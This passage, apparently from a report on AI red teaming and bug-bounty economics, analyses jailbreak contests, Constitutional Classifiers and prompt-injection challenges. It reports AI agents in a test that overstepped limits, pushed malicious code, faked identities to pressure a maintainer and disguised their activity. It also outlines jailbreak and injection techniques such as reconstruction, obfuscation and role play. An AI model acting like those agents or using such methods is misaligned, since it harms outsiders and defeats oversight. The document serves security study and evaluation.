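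The critics have a stronger case about what the public can learn from these reports. Companies usually choose the testers, the version tested and the examples they publish, and a company could say it did "red teaming" after either a week of light testing or months of work. The claim is much more informative if the company also reports which version was tested, how much access and time the testers had, what they tried and failed to do, and which flaws remained at launch.

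### When a test harms outsiders

The calculation earlier in this section included only the fees and delay from testing. Testing can also lead to security incidents, as AISI found in July 2026. It was running an exercise in which AI agents try to break into a simulated network. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had turned off the developers' filters against cyber misuse to measure what the models could do. On 28 July its security staff noticed data leaving a test system through Tor, a network that hides the origin of internet traffic.

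AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes an exercise that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. In ten runs, agents took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (about a fifth), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in a single run. The runs were connected, however, because one agent left accounts and instructions online that later agents found and used.

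In the most serious case, an agent submitted malicious code to a public open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to accept it. When someone publicly challenged the submission, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no resulting real-world harm. But AISI admits that in several cases only people's vigilance stopped the attempts.

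AISI blames part of this on its own set-up. It had not told the agents how they could use the internet or that they must not deceive real people. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the task seem impossible to solve without going outside the simulation. The activity began on 25 July, and AISI had no system for monitoring the runs in real time. Some agents behaved this way even with correct instructions, so the set-up does not explain everything. AISI later replayed the scenario and reported in October 2026 that Mythos 5 attacked no less often when told that its target was a real, unrelated person.

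A second accident had a simpler cause, a configuration mistake. OpenAI (2026) reports that Irregular, a company that tests its models, told the models they had no internet access when the mistake had connected them. The name of a fictional target happened to match a real web address, so a model broke into the real site using a basic vulnerability, then found and used login details for it. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that agents from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped the developers' own supposedly secure environments and hacked into companies.

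Mythos 5 was already in use at selected organisations when AISI ran its exercise, so this was not a test before launch. Tests before launch carry the same risk, however, since AISI says that open internet access and disabled filters had been common in evaluations of advanced models. AISI is now restricting internet access and building monitoring that can block an agent during a run. These limits make tests less like real attacks, so the tests may underestimate what a model can do. The incidents are a reason to contain tests better rather than skip them, because it would have been worse to discover Mythos 5's behaviour while a customer was using it.

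### What companies must do, and what they have promised

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models that pose what it calls systemic risk to carry out and document adversarial testing. They can show compliance by following the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Developers that sign the code's safety chapter agree to use independent evaluators as well as their own staff, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they cannot find qualified evaluators. The Act's duty falls on the model's developer, so it does not necessarily cover a business that connects the model to a mailbox and a payment system.

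The United States relies mainly on testing agreements with AI companies. CAISI announced its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. MeriTalk reports that CAISI has added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. In August 2026 the White House announced a framework for evaluating the abilities of advanced AI, but Hiscott and colleagues report that it decided not to publish the framework. Outsiders therefore cannot check a company's tests against it.

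In September 2026 companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December. An auditor could verify details that readers of system cards have to take on trust, such as how long testers had and which flaws the company left unfixed. However, the minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring auditors. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors, which does not satisfy researchers who want to test products without a developer's invitation.

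## Prize contests and jailbreak bounties

Prize contests let people attack an AI product without working for its developer or signing a testing contract. They also measure how hard the product is to break, provided the organisers count the people, hours and attempts. CAISI, which helped publish the results of one contest, considers such contests a unique way to assess the security of AI systems under attack. However, the organisers and their sponsors write the rules, which affect the result.

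### Anthropic's first classifiers

Anthropic has used contests to test Constitutional Classifiers, its defence against jailbreaks that ask for help with weapons. An input classifier reads the user's prompt, an output classifier reads the model's answer, and either can block the exchange.

To train the filters, Anthropic wrote a constitution, a plain-language list of what the model may and may not help with. It permits recipes for mustard, for example, but not for mustard gas. Claude used the list to write many prompts and answers in every category. Anthropic then translated some into other languages and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, so that the classifiers would learn to recognise a forbidden subject in disguise. When a new kind of attack appears, the company can amend the list and generate more examples.

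For the first trial, Anthropic protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a prototype of the classifiers and gave outsiders two months to try to jailbreak it. Participants received ten forbidden questions and could use any technique to find a universal jailbreak, a single one that produced detailed answers to all ten, for a reward of up to $15,000. According to *Constitutional Classifiers*, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more, but nobody found one.

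The prototype was too strict for a real product because it refused too many harmless requests, and it also needed a lot of computing power. Dangerous and harmless chemistry share much of their vocabulary, so a filter sensitive enough to catch disguised requests for a nerve agent is likely to block some students' homework questions too. Each false alarm became a refusal because no second check followed. A filter that blocked every request would pass any contest, so a contest result means little without the refusal rate.

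Anthropic revised the classifiers and tested them on 10,000 machine-written jailbreak prompts. The classifiers cut the share of prompts that worked on Claude from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, an increase that was not statistically significant, and required 23.7% more computation. Some of the jailbreak prompts targeted classifiers specifically, but the set was fixed.

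Anthropic therefore opened the revised system to the public from 3 to 10 February 2025 and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of work. The company offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight questions and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

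No entrant passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four did in the last two days. One used a universal jailbreak. Anthropic judged another entrant's method borderline because it required feeding the model parts of the last answer and making substantial changes for some other questions. The other two used several different jailbreaks, according to HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*. Anthropic paid the four entrants $55,000, including $25,000 for the two that had not won an advertised prize.

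The most successful methods were mostly old ones, such as ciphers, role play and replacing the names of chemicals with harmless words. The contest made these methods easier to refine than they would be in reality. Participants could see from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a real attacker would have to try out the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week. On a live product, it could have investigated users who kept triggering the classifiers and updated them in response.

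Grading introduced some errors. The grader was a copy of Claude that compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards, and it refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and 10% on the fourth question. Anthropic later estimated that rerunning an improved version of the grader would have changed 0.26% of all grades, and it regraded the work of two people who had failed only the last question. Results also depend on the passing standard. Under one set of grading instructions in *Constitutional Classifiers*, an answer passes if it covers a minimum number of topics from a list, so a lower minimum would produce more successes from the same attacks.

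### What the next version changed

Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes two kinds of attack that still worked in further testing. In a reconstruction attack, the user splits a harmful request into innocent-looking pieces, such as functions scattered through a computer program, and tells the model to reassemble and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the user gets the model to disguise its answer, for example by calling the ingredients of a weapon "food flavorings", so a classifier that checks only the answer may mistake it for a recipe.

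The next version evaluates the prompt and the answer together, so it can detect that the prompt set up the code. In tests with human attackers, this "exchange classifier" cut successful jailbreaks by more than half, but it needed 50% more computing power.

Anthropic offset this overhead by checking exchanges in two stages. While a model writes, it produces internal signals that developers normally discard. A very small classifier called a probe can read these signals with almost no extra computation. The probe screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger combination of classifiers, which makes the final decision. Anthropic can make the probe sensitive because a false alarm at this stage uses a little computing time instead of causing a refusal.

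In a month of traffic on Claude Sonnet 4.5, the new system refused 0.05% of harmless requests, compared with an earlier rate of 0.38%. It required about 1% more computing.

Red teamers made 198,000 attempts on the new system over more than 1,700 hours and found one high-risk vulnerability but no universal jailbreak. The second *Constitutional Classifiers* paper credits HackerOne with supporting the human testing, and AISI, CAISI and FAR.AI with attacking various versions of the system.

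Jailbreaks that get past a classifier can also make the model's answers less accurate. With some jailbreaks, the model's score on a difficult science test fell from 74% to as low as 32%, so an attacker who needed accurate instructions might receive wrong ones. But the drop varied between jailbreaks, and Anthropic expects that attackers could find methods that preserve more of the model's ability.

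### Contests for hijacking agents

Other contests target agents, which can do damage through their actions as well as their answers. Gray Swan, a company that tests models for AI developers, hosts many of these contests on its website. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* counts 19 public contests since September 2024, with 8.5 million conversations, 147 models and more than $1 million in prizes.

Participants in a contest in March and April 2025 attacked 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces and services. In one scenario, a shopping agent had information that its user was 14, and the attacker had to make it buy a gun. Participants could write to an agent directly or plant text in material that it would read. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts, over 62,000 of which succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every kind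 of behaviour tested.

The organisers then selected 4,700 successful attacks and tried them on 19 models, including some that had not been in the contest. The models broke their rules on between 20% and 60% of the behaviours when given one attack per behaviour, and most failed on nearly all of them when given ten. A company could therefore use a contest's results to test later products cheaply, but only against fixed attacks.

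A later contest focused on indirect prompt injection and required attackers to hide what they had done. In one scenario, a user asks an assistant to check for urgent emails. The attacker controls the text of a marketing email and must use it to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and omit that message from its summary. The user would see an ordinary summary and miss the deadline.

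*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attack attempts on 13 models and succeeded 8,648 times. The attackers' success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. At least one attack succeeded against Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios, and against Gemini 2.5 Pro in all 37. The attackers knew more than most criminals would, because they could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to make the agent take.

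Attacks that worked on the strongest model, Opus 4.5, were also the most likely to work on the others. When Dziemian and colleagues reran 44 of these attacks, between 44% and 81% succeeded on each of the other models. None of the attacks collected against Qwen3 VL, a much weaker model, worked on Opus 4.5. The organisers gave each developer the attacks on its own models and gave AISI and CAISI the full set. They published only 95 attacks, all of which had worked on Qwen and failed on every closed model.

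Success rates per attempt again varied widely between models in a Gray Swan contest in November 2026, from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. That range is slightly wider than the one Dziemian and colleagues found, but the models and the contest had both changed, so the comparison cannot show whether AI products in general have become safer.

### How to read a success rate

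The spring 2025 contest had 62,000 successes in 1.8 million attempts, a success rate of about 3.4%. A table in *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* gives an overall rate of 12.7% because it divides successes by user sessions, and one session can contain several attempts. For example, a session with four failures and one success has a success rate of 20% per attempt but 100% per session. The two overall figures would agree if the average session contained between three and four attempts.

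The method of averaging can also change the reported success rate. Suppose attackers succeed in 1,000 of 100,000 attempts on one model and in 100 of 1,000 attempts on another. The combined success rate is about 1.1%, but the average of the two models' rates is 5.5%, because it gives both models equal weight even though the second was attacked far less often.

Participants in the injection contest could try an attack privately and submit it for judging only if it looked promising. They submitted 67,634 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues report an overall success rate of 3.2%, which counts all attempts, submitted or not. The rate among submitted attempts was 12.8%.

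The definition of success matters just as much. Gemini 2.5 Pro carried out the attacker's action in about 16% of attempts, but the attack success rate was 8.5% because only about half of those attacks also met the conditions for the reply to the user, such as hiding the injection. The 16% figure may be more relevant to a company worried about stolen money, and the 8.5% figure to one that relies on users to notice problems.

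Models can face unequal conditions even when a contest measures them all the same way. OpenAI's o3 was added to the 2025 contest late, when participants already had attacks that worked on other models, and the organisers warn that this may have inflated the rate of successful attacks against it. Prizes for the total number of successful attacks may have had a similar effect, since they reward people for repeating a method that works.

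Some testers report whether any attack on a scenario worked. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the AI company Reflection, gives both this measure and the success rate of individual attempts for a test by Gray Swan's automated attacker. In several subjects, individual attempts rarely succeeded, but in most scenarios the attacker found at least one method that worked.

### Contests at DEF CON

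Two contests at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas, had broader aims. In August 2023, more than 2,000 people took 50-minute turns attacking chatbots from eight companies. Their tasks ranged from extracting hidden information to producing political misinformation. The short turns let many people take part and showed what a newcomer could do quickly, but left little time to develop a difficult attack. The results were therefore weak evidence of what skilled attackers, who might work on one product for weeks, could do.

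In the 2024 contest, 495 participants submitted reports of flaws in OLMo, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, instead of competing on the number of successful attacks. A panel paid those who showed that the model's documentation needed to change, for instance because the model performed worse at a task than the documentation implied. The contest therefore covered failures that involve no attacker, which a jailbreak contest would miss.

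*To Err is AI* (2024) describes the event as a test of whether the reporting practices of conventional security could work for a wider range of harms. The organisers gave participants little direction, hoping for creative and unexpected findings, so someone had to decide whether each report described a flaw. In Anthropic's challenge, a program could check for success using criteria set in advance, but it could detect only the eight failures that the company had chosen.

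### What contestants earn

Prize money divided by the number of participants or hours gives a rough price for this work. In the table, the price for Anthropic's prototype is calculated as if one person had won the full $15,000. The number of hours participants spent on Gray Swan's contests is unknown.

| Contest | Prizes | Participants | Average per person | Average per hour | Average per successful attack |
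|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's prototype | $15,000 (if won once) | 183 | $82 | $5 | No universal jailbreak |
| Anthropic's public challenge, 2025 | $55,000 | 339 | $162 | $15 | $13,750 per winning team |
| Gray Swan's agent contest, 2025 | $171,800 | About 2,000 | $86 | Unknown | $2.77 |
| Gray Swan's injection contest | $40,000 | 464 | $86 | Unknown | $4.63 |

The $171,800 figure is what Gray Swan (2025) says it awarded. For the injection contest, the table uses the advertised prize pool.

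Average winnings overstate what a typical contestant earns, because most people win nothing. In Anthropic's public challenge, participants worked for about 11 hours each on average, and four teams won all the money. The average of $162 per participant may also be too high, because the participant count may exclude people who passed no questions. Anthropic counts 339 participants, and its chart shows the same number passing the first question.

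This is cheap labour for the company. At the hypothetical expert rate of $150 an hour used earlier, 3,700 hours would cost $555,000, about ten times what Anthropic paid. But most of the hours probably came from people who couldn't get hired at that rate, and the company also had to build the challenge, run the model and check the results. The comparison is fairest for the few people who succeeded. If each winning team had spent 90 hours on the challenge, the prizes would have averaged about $150 an hour.

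A contestant who works only for money has to consider the chance of losing. An expert who expects to spend 50 hours, charges $150 an hour and has a 10% chance of winning would need a prize of $75,000 to break even. Both of Anthropic's trials would have been poor choices for that person.

Many people evidently enter for reasons other than prize money. Anthropic's public challenge began with no prize. Contests can also lead to paid work. Gray Swan invites its best performers to join tests for its customers, according to Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Such rewards attract students and enthusiasts more than established experts, who already have work and a reputation.

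### When nobody wins

Attackers spent more than 3,000 hours on Anthropic's prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, but they found one for the revised version within 3,700 hours. The prototype was stricter, so it may well have been harder to break, but luck could also explain the difference.

Suppose contestants find universal jailbreaks at random, at an average rate of one every H hours. The chance that they find none in t hours is:

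e^(−t/H)

One discovery in 3,700 hours suggests that H is about 3,700, though a single discovery gives only a very rough estimate. If the prototype had been exactly as weak as the system that was broken, the chance of finding no universal jailbreak in 3,000 hours would have been about 44%. For the next-generation classifiers, with 1,700 hours, the same calculation gives 63%. The lack of a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that either system was stronger than the broken one. Better evidence for the newer classifiers comes from the tests in which judging the prompt and answer together cut successful attacks by more than half.

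A contest without a winner can still show that a system is not easy to break. If a success took 1,000 hours of work on average, there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none in 3,000 hours. Under these assumptions, breaking the prototype probably required more than 1,000 hours of work by people like the contestants. At $150 an hour, 1,000 hours would cost $150,000, which would deter most individuals but not a government or a well-funded criminal group.

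The weakest assumption is that every hour counts equally. The 183 people who attacked the prototype averaged about 16 hours each. One expert working for 1,000 hours could learn how the filter behaves and build tools to exploit it, while 60 people working for 16 hours each may repeat the same early mistakes. Davies and colleagues later used an automated method to produce universal jailbreaks against such filters, an attack that takes preparation.

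A contest's results can depend on a few skilled people. Dziemian and colleagues found one template that worked, with minor changes, in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models. It placed the agent inside a fictional simulation with a fake control panel, and one person made every successful attack that used it. If that person had not entered the three-week contest, the same models would have looked safer.

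The rules also determine which successes count. Two of the four winning teams in Anthropic's public challenge got detailed answers to every question, but Anthropic did not consider their jailbreaks universal. If only those two teams had finished, Anthropic could truthfully have announced that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Yet a person planning one attack needs answers to only a few questions and could use a different jailbreak for each.

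Some people may also find an attack and not submit it. Entrants must give their attack to the developer, who will probably try to block it. Someone who uses a jailbreak for other purposes, or expects a better offer, therefore has a reason to stay silent. When contests recur every few months, contestants may also save a good method for a later one. Waiting risks someone else submitting it first, so a prize for the first success should discourage this. A larger prize should bring out more of the withheld attacks, but nobody knows how many there are or how many would stay hidden.

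Failed attacks are more informative when the same people attack several targets. In the injection contest, Gray Swan gave every participant the models under random false names, and most models had between 130 and 160 attackers. Participants beat Gemini 2.5 Pro in every scenario, which shows that they were capable and that the tasks were possible. Their failure to beat Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios is therefore much stronger evidence of that model's resistance than the same failure in a contest with one target. Dziemian and colleagues also found no clear link between the number of people who attacked a model and the attack success rate. They caution against treating the rates as measures of security in real use, because effort was uneven.

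A company that tests only its own product could include an older version with a known weakness. If contestants didn't find that weakness, their failure to break the new version would be little evidence that it was secure. The company could also report the cost of a successful attack in dollars, as FAR.AI did in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*. A dollar figure is easier to compare with what an attacker might gain than a statement that nobody won.

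### A smaller pool of able testers

Contest results will become harder to interpret if fewer people are good at attacking the newest products. Matt Fredrikson, Gray Swan's chief executive, believes this is already happening. When the company opened its contest site in September 2024, most targets were chatbots, and the best contestant at tricking them was a lawyer from Melbourne. Weak models failed within minutes, and even the best usually failed within about a day.

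Attacking agents takes more technical skill. A contestant may have to set up a software environment, understand which tools the agent can use, and plant text on a web page or forum where the agent will find it. Fredrikson told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do this. Gray Swan's online community has stayed at about 15,000 members, but he said it would be shrinking without the company's efforts to keep people involved.

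Fredrikson knows these testers better than almost anyone, but his company also sells testing and training, so it benefits from a shortage of testers. The public figures are inconclusive. Participation fell from almost 2,000 people in the spring 2025 contest to 464 in the injection contest, but smaller prizes could explain the whole decline. The prize money fell by almost exactly the same proportion, so the average was $86 per person in both contests.

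Gray Swan's largest contest so far could be a better test of whether prize money still attracts participants. It opened on 20 October 2026 with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection, and released new scenarios each week until 2 November. *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the targets as production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product. At $86 in prizes per person, the contest would attract about 3,500 people. A much lower turnout would suggest that money is no longer enough. Reflection's November report and the front page of Gray Swan's tracker in early December did not include any results.

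The contest's rules also address the risk that an agent will attack outsiders during a test, as happened at AISI in July. A person must direct each agent, and Gray Swan bans contestants who ignore an agent that is doing something it shouldn't. The company also tries to break out of its own simulated environments and watches for signs that an agent has done so. Public contests use only models with safeguards. Gray Swan keeps versions without safeguards for private contests, where it vets participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

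Gray Swan now offers beginners' challenges and training certificates to bring in new people. Fredrikson thinks an undergraduate with no technical background could become competent without years of experience. OpenAI is relying more on automation. Wallace and colleagues built GPT-Red because they consider existing red-teaming methods too hard to scale. An automated attacker reduces the need for people to repeat known kinds of attack, but inventing new kinds takes more skill than most contests have paid for.

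## Economic models of what a bug bounty should pay

A bug bounty works only if the reward is high enough to make someone search for a flaw and low enough for the company to gain from buying the report. Economists have modelled both sides of this trade, mostly for conventional software, but several of their assumptions do not hold for flaws in AI products.

### The researcher's choice

Suppose a researcher is deciding whether to spend a week looking for a flaw. The search is worthwhile if:

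p × (V + R) + E > C

Here p is the chance of finding a bug that earns a reward, V is the reward, R is the value of the reputation a find brings, E is the enjoyment of searching, and C is the cost of the researcher's time.

A researcher who values their time at $60 an hour and expects to spend 40 hours searching faces a cost of $2,400. If the chance of a paid find is 2%, a researcher who cares only about money needs a reward of at least $120,000. One who also values the fun of the search at $1,400 and the credit for a find at $10,000 needs only $40,000.

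Reputation can be worth more than that because, as *Given Enough Eyeballs, All Bugs Are Shallow* (2016) points out, a long series of finds may lead to a permanent job. A company that makes researchers sign a non-disclosure agreement removes some of this benefit and should expect to pay more. In the same paper's model, each further flaw is harder to find than the last, which gives researchers a reason to leave an old programme for a newly launched one.

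### Rivals and duplicates

Most bounties pay only the first person to report a flaw. Google treats reports as duplicates if they stem from the same underlying problem, according to *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (2025). *Observations From an Online Security Competition and Its Implications on Crowdsourced Security* (2022) reports that duplicates make up 30–40% of submissions to bounty programmes. If 35% of our researcher's finds were duplicates, the chance of a paid find would fall from 2% to 1.3%, and the necessary reward would rise from $120,000 to about $185,000.

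Gersbach, Mamageishvili and Pitsuwan (2023), in *Crowdsearch*, model what happens when everyone makes this calculation at once. A company invites a number of people to look for one flaw. They differ in what a search would cost them, but anyone who searches has the same chance of finding the flaw. If several people find it, one of them wins the reward at random. Each person then searches only if their cost is below a threshold:

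threshold = V × (chance that anyone finds the flaw) ÷ (expected number of searchers)

A higher reward raises the threshold, while inviting more people lowers it because each person expects more competition. Inviting more people can therefore reduce the chance that anyone finds the flaw. In one example, where few people have low costs, the chance falls from 31.1% with two people invited to 29.2% with four. The effect is small and matters less when a flaw is hard to find, so it probably should not worry a company looking for universal jailbreaks.

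Even an unlimited crowd may fail to find a flaw. For example, a company might offer $10,000 for a flaw that each searcher has a 50% chance of finding. If searchers' costs are spread evenly between $2,500 and $12,500, the chance that someone finds it is 48% with 10 people invited and 74% with 100, and it never passes 80% however many are invited. If costs are spread evenly between zero and $10,000 instead, the chance is 78% with 10 people and over 99% with 100. This second crowd includes people who would search for almost no pay because they enjoy it or want the recognition, and a company that admits only established professionals may lose them.

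*Artificial Bugs for Crowdsearch* (2024) models another way to attract people, in which the company plants its own bugs and offers prizes for finding those too. On an AI product, planted flaws would also help the company judge how hard people had looked.

### What a report is worth to the company

A report is valuable to a company because of the loss it avoids once it has fixed the flaw. Before paying the reward, the company gains:

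h × f × L − T

Here h is the chance that attackers would otherwise exploit the flaw, L is the company's loss if they did, f is the share of the loss that the fix prevents, and T is the cost of triage and repair. Suppose h is 10%, L is $2.5 million, f is 100%, and T is $50,000. The report is then worth $200,000, which is the most the company should pay.

A company should usually offer a reward smaller than the value it places on finding the flaw. Suppose that value is $200,000, and the company can invite a very large crowd in which each searcher has a 2% chance of success and time that costs at least $2,400. Gersbach and colleagues' formula for this case gives a best reward of about $153,000. About 26 people would search, with a 40% chance that at least one of them found the flaw. One more searcher would raise that chance by 1.2 percentage points (2% of the 60% of cases in which everyone else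 fails). That increase is worth about $2,400 to the company, which only just covers the extra searcher's time, so a larger reward would attract people whose time costs more than their search is worth.

Triage can use up much of the gain from a bug bounty, because staff must also read the invalid reports. If each report takes $200 of staff time and one in 20 is valid, triage costs $4,000 per valid report. Measures against spam also add friction for researchers. *Bug Bounty Programs in the AI Era* (2026) models researchers as joining until the last one is indifferent between joining and staying out, so the extra friction drives some of them away.

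Attackers are also looking for flaws. Gal-Or, Hydari and Telang (2024), in *Merchants of Vulnerabilities*, model a race in which ethical and malicious hackers choose how hard to search and only the first to find a severe flaw gains from it. The company's best reward is:

V = ½ × (L + kG − R) − S

G is what attackers expect to gain from the flaw, and k is the ethical hackers' cost of searching divided by the attackers' cost. S is the cost of improving the ethical hackers' chances of finding the flaw before attackers do. S rises with the number of ethical hackers and falls as the product becomes more likely to contain a severe flaw.

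Each extra dollar of potential loss raises the best reward by 50 cents, and each extra dollar of reputation lowers it by 50 cents. The reward rises by only half the extra loss because the company must also pay the higher amount to people who would have reported the flaw for less. If AI tools make searching cheaper for attackers than for ethical hackers, k rises and so does the best reward. When attackers' gains are large enough, a reward high enough to change the outcome isn't worth paying.

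In the model by Gal-Or and colleagues, any viable bounty increases the company's profit. But the profit calculation leaves out triage, and they acknowledge that many poor reports could slow the handling of good ones. In their basic model, a company with a bounty also launches earlier, since ethical hackers may catch what its own testers missed. They still advise companies to use bounties only as a supplement to strong testing before launch.

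### Rewards as a measure of security

An unclaimed reward might give customers evidence of a product's security. *Quantitatively Differentiating System Security* (Schechter, 2002) defines a system's "cost to break" as the lowest expected cost for anyone to discover and exploit a vulnerability in it. A company could offer $10,000 for every vulnerability and fix each one until the reports stopped, then claim that its product cost at least $10,000 to break. If it could also buy a working attack on a competitor's product for $5,000, it would have shown that the competitor's product was weaker.

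Schechter suggests starting with a low reward and raising it over time to avoid overpaying. The person who can find a flaw most cheaply can't wait long for a higher reward, because someone else may report it first.

An unclaimed reward does not prove that finding a flaw costs more than the reward. In the earlier example, a find costs researchers $120,000 of time on average, yet a reward of $153,000 goes unclaimed 60% of the time. Skilled researchers may also not have heard of the offer, or may not trust the company to pay. FAR.AI avoids this problem in its leaderboard by having researchers attack each model and reporting the cost, though the results depend on the researchers' skill.

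Ozment (2004), in *Bug Auctions*, treats Schechter's rising reward as an auction in which the price climbs until someone sells. In his example, a company offers $100 before launch and adds $1 an hour. (He writes "$1/day", but his calculations use hours.) A tester who reports a minor fault after ten hours receives $11, a tenth of the current reward, and the reward returns to $100. After two weeks without a report, the reward reaches $436 and the company launches the product. The reward then restarts at $250, for security flaws only. After 32 days without a report, the company can advertise an unclaimed reward of $1,018.

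In Schechter's design, a trusted third party checks the reports, so the company cannot avoid paying by falsely calling one a duplicate. Ozment would have this party hold the reward money too. He recommends a high opening reward to encourage people to learn how the product works. He would also let the company withhold part of the reward if criminals exploit a flaw before the patch is ready, which discourages finders from selling the flaw a second time.

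Ozment also lists problems he cannot solve. Customers use a product in ways its testers never tried, so a company that promises a fixed price may face a large bill just after launch. It must start paying for reports it used to receive free. The resulting patches may make its product look less secure than one nobody has examined. An employee could plant a flaw and share the reward with an outside tester, and he doubts that a company can fully prevent this.

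Ozment raises a deeper objection, taken from the security researcher Eric Rescorla, that finding flaws may not reduce the total cost of break-ins. If a product has very many flaws and people find them at random, removing one hardly affects an attacker, who will probably find a different one. For conventional software, the high rate of duplicates is evidence against this, because it means people often find the same flaws.

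Financial Cryptography's *The Market Price of a Vulnerability* (2006) summarises a paper in which Rainer Böhme compared five ways of trading information about vulnerabilities: rewards, auctions, brokers, insurance and exploit derivatives. Brokers buy reports and pass them to subscribers, who each paid an annual fee of more than ten times the price of a report. The objection to brokers is that, as Kannan and Telang found, an unregulated one can profit by leaking what it knows.

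An exploit derivative is a contract that pays a fixed sum if someone breaks a named product by a certain date. If a contract that pays $100 sells for $20, traders think the chance of a break is about 20%. Böhme judged both derivatives and insurance acceptable but saw an advantage in derivatives, because their prices give a timely signal, while insurance probably has high transaction costs. He offered this comparison only as a starting point for discussion.

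Derivatives would be awkward to use for AI products because traders would have to agree on what counts as a break. AISI's record suggests that a contract on whether a universal jailbreak exists would almost always pay out, so its price would reveal little. A contract on whether experts can find one within ten hours would be more informative. Someone holding many such contracts could also profit by paying for an attack.

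### Why AI flaws are harder to price

A report's value to the company depends heavily on how well the fix works. If a new filter prevents only half the expected loss in the earlier example, the report's value falls from $200,000 to $75,000. A researcher who works only for money needs at least $120,000, so no reward suits both sides. The report may still be worth buying if the company can limit the damage in another way, such as removing the tool that a hijacked agent would misuse.

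Slashdot's *Bug Bounties Don't Help If Bugs Never Run Out* describes an "infinite bug threshold", an amount of effort that always turns up another flaw. If seven hours of expert work always produces a new jailbreak, buying one jailbreak leaves attackers no worse off. A report is worth much more if it helps the developer block a class of attacks. Anthropic did something like this when it began judging prompts and answers together. A company could therefore pay more for a new method than for a new wording of an old one.

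A company that paid for jailbreaks would have to decide which ones count as duplicates. GitLab's engineers can check whether two reports concern the same faulty code, but two role-play jailbreaks have no shared line of code to check. If the company treats all role play as one flaw, everyone after the first finder earns nothing, and people will stop looking for new versions. If it treats each rewording as a new flaw, it may pay for the same weakness hundreds of times.

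Rewards are also hard to set when an attack works only some of the time. OpenAI requires a reported hijacking to work at least half the time, so an attack that works 40% of the time earns nothing, even though someone with five independent tries would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. Paying 40% of the full reward would still undervalue the attack. A fairer reward would depend on the chance of at least one success in the number of tries an attacker could make before someone noticed. An attacker might get one or two tries when emailing a cautious company, but hundreds when jailbreaking a public chatbot.

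Any success-rate threshold also makes payment partly a matter of luck. Suppose a company runs each reported attack ten times and pays only if at least five runs succeed. An attack that works half the time would have a 38% chance of failing this test, while one that works 40% of the time would have a 37% chance of passing. More runs would reduce these errors but make triage more expensive.

### Flaws that several companies share

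The reruns by Dziemian and colleagues showed that some attacks work on many companies' models. Suppose a jailbreak affects five companies and a report would be worth $60,000 to each. Together they would gain $300,000, far more than the $120,000 a researcher needs, but no company would pay $120,000 alone. Each would also prefer that another company pay and share the details.

The researcher could try to collect five separate rewards, but a non-disclosure agreement with the first company may prevent this, and that company may not want to help its competitors. Schechter's scheme would worsen the problem because it relies on companies buying flaws in competitors' products and keeping them secret so the competitors cannot fix them.

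One way to pay for AI bug bounties is through a shared fund. For conventional software, *Bug Bounty of Last Resort* (2021) proposes an industry-wide programme, because many small vendors and important open-source projects cannot afford their own. Similar gaps exist in AI, where a small business may build a product on another company's model and have no money for a bounty. Researchers were already treating AI flaws as a common problem in 2018, when Brundage, Avin and colleagues, in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, urged AI researchers to explore the responsible disclosure of AI vulnerabilities and other practices from computer security.

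If the five companies each paid $30,000 into a fund, the fund could offer the researcher $120,000 and spend the remaining $30,000 on triage. Each company would come out $30,000 ahead. However, a company could refuse to contribute and still benefit from what the others learned. The fund could share reports only with its members, but that would leave the refusing company's users exposed.

Governments or charities could fill the funding gap, and they have good reason to do so for the most dangerous jailbreaks. Most victims of a weapon made with a jailbreak's help would be outside the company, so even a company with no rivals would pay less for such a report than it is worth to society. However, outside money would not make a flaw fixable. A fund would also have to tell several companies about each attack while some were still working on a fix, which creates the same risk of leaks as using a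 broker does.

### Outbidding other buyers

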